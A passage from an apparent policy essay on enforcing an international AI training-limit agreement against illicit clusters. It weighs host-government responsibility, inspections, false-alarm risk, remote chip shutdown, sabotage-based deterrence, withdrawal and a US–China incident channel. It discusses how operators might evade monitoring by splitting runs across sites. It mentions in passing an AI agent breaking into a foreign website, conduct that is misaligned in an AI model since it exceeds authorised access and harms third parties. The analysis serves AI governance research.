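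The combination is hardest to apply when an innocent host refuses consent and the danger is extreme. It then implies that other states should stop the run anyway, which existing law may forbid if the host is not a party. The plea of necessity does not excuse the use of force. A government that acted then would be asking others to forgive a breach of the law, and it should need far better evidence than the presumption in Article II.

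### A thousand chips in a provincial warehouse

An engineer at an electricity company tells a foreign embassy that a provincial warehouse has drawn a steady 1.3 megawatts for five days. Shipping records suggest that the warehouse holds about 1,000 smuggled H100s. If training began when the power draw began, the training run has 24 days left at the slower speed and just under seven at the faster one. The embassy's government does not know which speed applies, so it should plan for the shorter time.

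Both countries are parties to the agreement. If the foreign government waits five days for a clarification and then another day for access, the council will have less than a day to agree on the inspection. The foreign government should request the inspection at once and use the five-day exchange for questions that can wait, such as who owns the company.

The table applies the synthesis to five kinds of host. The danger is the same in each, so the time available is too.

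| The host government | Whom to ask | What to offer | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps (rung 1) | The national police | Evidence and technical advice | The operator |
| Cannot stop it (rung 2) | The government, for its consent to a joint operation | Engineers, transport and, if necessary, armed police | The operator, then the coalition |
| Ignores it (rung 3) | The head of government, with a deadline in hours | A private way to comply | The operator and the host |
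| Encourages it (rung 4) | The head of government, and the police who could enter | A way to comply without a public retreat | The operator and the host |
| Directs it (rungs 7, 9 and 10) | Whoever can order the project to stop | Terms for ending the dispute | The host |

**A host that helps** can cut the power within hours. The police should then secure the chips and disks and stop anyone from leaving with a copy of the model. Training teams normally save unfinished versions, and one that is three-quarters trained may already be useful. The police should not smash the chips, because the draft requires international oversight of their destruction. The host owes nothing, and it can recover its costs by selling or confiscating the operator's property where the agreement allows.

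**A host that cannot act alone** may still be able to cut the power. If a militia keeps the police out of the province, the national grid company may still control the line that feeds the warehouse. Diesel generators could keep the chips running temporarily, but the operators would need regular fuel deliveries, which are easier to stop than power from a cable. The host can also invite foreign officers, as Iraq invited American aircraft in 2014. Under the draft, the Executive Council's members fund the coalition's regular budget, so the United States and China would bear most of the cost if the operator could not. Making the host pay would give other weak governments a reason not to report such discoveries.

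If the government refuses all of this, other states should stop treating it as merely weak.

**A host that ignores the warning** could end the run with one police visit. The foreign government should contact officials senior to those who failed to answer, in case the message never reached anyone with authority. It can state what it will do if inspectors are not inside by the next evening. Sanctions are useful here mainly as a threat, because the run will be over before they do much damage. If the deadline passes, remotely disabling the cluster would do far less harm than a missile, and Schmitt and Watts' reasoning about hacking a gang's server might support it as a countermeasure. This would not work on a smuggled cluster with no internet connection. The host should later pay for the search for copies of the model, since its delay made the search necessary.

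**A host that encourages the run** has made it harder for itself to back down. Ministers who have praised the company as a national champion will not want foreign inspectors filmed at its gate, but they might agree to close the warehouse for breaking electrical safety rules. Because a government that praises the operators may not control them, a police officer at the switchboard is a better safeguard than a minister's promise. Otherwise the response should resemble that for rung 3, with a little less patience, because the government cannot claim ignorance of the project.

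**A host that directs the run** can stop it faster than anyone, with a single order. An attack on the warehouse is likely to achieve least against this host, because its officials can copy the unfinished model to a disk and continue elsewhere, and the warning may prompt them to do so. Destroying the chips would delay the project and cost the government about $31 million, which matters more if other countries control the supply of replacements. But a lasting halt needs the government's agreement. If the response depended only on fault, this host would face the most force, even though force has the least lasting effect here.

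If, however, a military laboratory has started the run without national leaders' knowledge (rung 8), those leaders may be the best available allies for a few hours. Other states should treat them as allies until they have had a chance to shut the project down.

### Mistakes, vetoes and wilful ignorance

A false accusation could start a war, and the risk is serious because most buildings that draw a megawatt are not used for illicit training. In an invented example, ten of 10,000 such sites hide illicit clusters. A search that correctly flags nine of the ten but also flags 5 per cent of the other sites produces nine true alarms and about 500 false ones. Fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged sites would hold an illicit cluster, so even a fairly accurate search gives no grounds for a strike.

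An alarm of that kind justifies asking for an inspection, which does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. Before taking more destructive action, a government should have evidence from separate sources, such as shipping records and a witness from inside the building. It should also prefer reversible measures. After a mistaken power cut, for example, the host can reconnect the warehouse the next morning and claim compensation for the lost day.

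The draft makes this cautious approach difficult when the host is powerful. The Executive Council needs consensus for all proactive decisions, including approving an inspection, so the United States or China could block inspections of its own sites or an ally's. Because Article XII leaves protective action to the parties themselves, a veto can block an inspection, the mildest way of checking a suspicion, but can't block even the most violent protective action.

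Scher and colleagues partly address this by having each power verify compliance using its own intelligence services. That gives the United States and China some assurance about each other but does little for a third country, which has no seat on the council and may have no satellites. The drafters could bar a council member from voting on inspections of its own territory, but neither power would be likely to sign. In practice, the synthesis would govern how powerful states treat smaller hosts, but fear of retaliation would influence how the United States and China treat each other more than the synthesis would.

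A further objection is that a host gains by not knowing. If a government is at fault only once it knows about a training run, a prudent minister will avoid asking. The draft's inventory duties weaken this strategy, but they also mean that a government that discovers a run late exposes its own earlier failure to look. A safe harbour would help. If a host reports a run before anyone else raises it and lets inspectors in, other parties should waive any claim over its failure to find the run sooner. They should withdraw that protection if the evidence shows that officials already knew and waited until the run had finished.

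Operators can also split the work. Ten sites in ten countries, each with 100 chips, could together replace the warehouse, and the host governments might be on different rungs. If one helpful government closes its site, the other nine sites can continue at up to nine-tenths of the speed. Other states should therefore look first for the people coordinating the run and for the connections between the sites. Barnett suggests that internet providers could search for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though he accepts that a competent operator might evade detection.

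The draft's rule against assisting prohibited research makes it harder for a government to excuse itself by saying its share was small. A ministry that knowingly supplies one site, or the engineers for it, has assisted the project even if someone abroad is in charge. The rule does not cover a government that did not know its local customer belonged to a larger network. Each government should face consequences based on what it knew and contributed, with the most severe for the one that organised the run.

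Something similar can happen when the customer and the chips are in different countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese entities. This is an export restriction between rivals, but an agreement on a shared training limit would face the same practical problem, because the government that can switch off the chips may have no power over the people using them.

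### Regimes that rely on threatened sabotage

Some proposals would skip most of this procedure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state refrains from an aggressive bid to dominate AI because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage would begin with covert cyber attacks and could escalate to strikes on data centres.

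Such a regime responds to danger and does not need to grade the host's responsibility. It also needs no council's approval, so nobody can veto it. The threat may work well against a project that a government runs itself, because the people who would lose the data centre also decide whether to build it.

Threatening the host government works less well on the lower rungs, because a threat cannot deter a government from running a warehouse it does not control. The threat might persuade it to search harder for hidden clusters, but only if finding and reporting one made the government safer. If rivals would bomb the site regardless, the host has a reason to hide what it finds. Even an enforcement regime that ignores blame would therefore have to promise cooperative hosts some protection, which would mean taking the lower rungs into account.

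MIRI's draft relies on deterrence too. According to its commentary, chips in declared facilities are easier to watch and disable, and expecting their chips to be disabled discourages people from cheating. Its list of possible monitoring methods includes a way for the Executive Council to switch off chips remotely if it cannot verify compliance. Remote shutdown would be much safer than sabotage, because the Council could correct a mistake by switching the chips back on. But smugglers would look for chips without that feature, so the chips in the warehouse would probably lack it.

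### Leaving the agreement

A host that expects punishment might leave the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends limiting training for a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing the limit. He would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

Finke bases the four months on how quickly a rival outside the agreement could catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so a signatory that saw a rival start building could leave in time to stay ahead. The period suits that purpose, but the warehouse could complete four small illicit runs in a row before its host's withdrawal took effect. The host would remain bound until then, so announcing its departure should not delay an inspection.

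Article XII would still apply to a host that left the agreement, because it covers non-members. Leaving would also make chips harder for the host to buy, because the draft sets a presumption against selling them to countries outside the agreement. Other states might dispute the withdrawal. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

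His paper also gives a reason to consider how far a government is at fault. He assumes, pessimistically, that signatories will be unable to shut down each other's AI projects. The great powers would then comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. That deterrent works only if other governments believe the accusation and can tell a government that failed to prevent a violation from one that cheated. If every government whose territory hosted an illicit training run suffered the same disgrace, a government would lose little more by ordering a run than by failing to stop one.

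In Finke's main example of a justified withdrawal, a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips to reach the limit and begins building. If the parties respond too gently to such a host, some of them may conclude that restraint has become dangerous and leave. Failing to stop a training run can therefore damage the agreement, even if the model turns out to be ordinary.

### Whether existing law already requires regulation

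A new agreement would not bind countries that stayed out of it, but they may already have a duty to regulate AI. The argument for such a duty starts from due diligence and the ICJ's 2025 climate opinion, which treated a state's failure to regulate private companies as a possible wrong in itself. By that reasoning, a government that leaves advanced AI unregulated may already be breaking international law if the AI could cause a disaster abroad.

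The International Law Commission's separate 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm offer some support. They cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm or a high probability of lesser harm, and would require a state to authorise such activities beforehand. That would fit AI training quite well if the risk is real. But the articles are not a treaty, and they apply only to harm that an activity causes "through its physical consequences", such as smoke or floodwater. Harm from a model that someone copies and uses in another country is very different from those examples.

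The other difficulty is foreseeability. Climate law rests on decades of measurements and on treaties that nearly every state has joined, but experts still disagree widely about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, and states have not agreed on a threshold for dangerous training. A government could argue in good faith that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP creates no serious risk, and Scher and colleagues' own account of current methods would support that argument.

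The argument supports a duty to pay some attention to known dangers. A government that received detailed evidence of an imminent attack using a model on its territory could not ignore that evidence merely because the attackers used AI. But the argument does not make MIRI's numerical limits legally binding on every state. A non-member that declined to inspect the warehouse would politically resemble a rung 3 government, but other states could usually respond only with retorsion unless they could prove a more specific danger.

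### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The first warning about a secret training run would be safer if governments already had an agreed way to send it. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that on 25 September 2026 the White House announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The two countries would be the first members of the draft's Executive Council, so a working channel between them would be more useful than one between almost any other pair.

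The Greek technology outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

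Company reports would help with accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign website, but they would not reveal the warehouse, whose operators are hiding from their own government. To use the channel for illicit training, the two sides would need to exchange intelligence about suspected sites, and each would worry about exposing its sources. They could start by sharing only an address and requesting an inspection, which would reveal less than sharing the evidence.

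The two governments had still not set up the channel by November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they had agreed to establish it and that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that President Trump announced "joint guardrails" without saying what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

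None of these summit reports says the channel had begun operating, and neither government has accepted a limit on training that the other could accuse it of breaking. The channel could still be useful before any such limit exists. If officials use it to report and investigate ordinary AI accidents, each side will learn how quickly the other answers and whether its explanations prove true. That record would later help both governments judge whether a slow reply about a warehouse was unusual.
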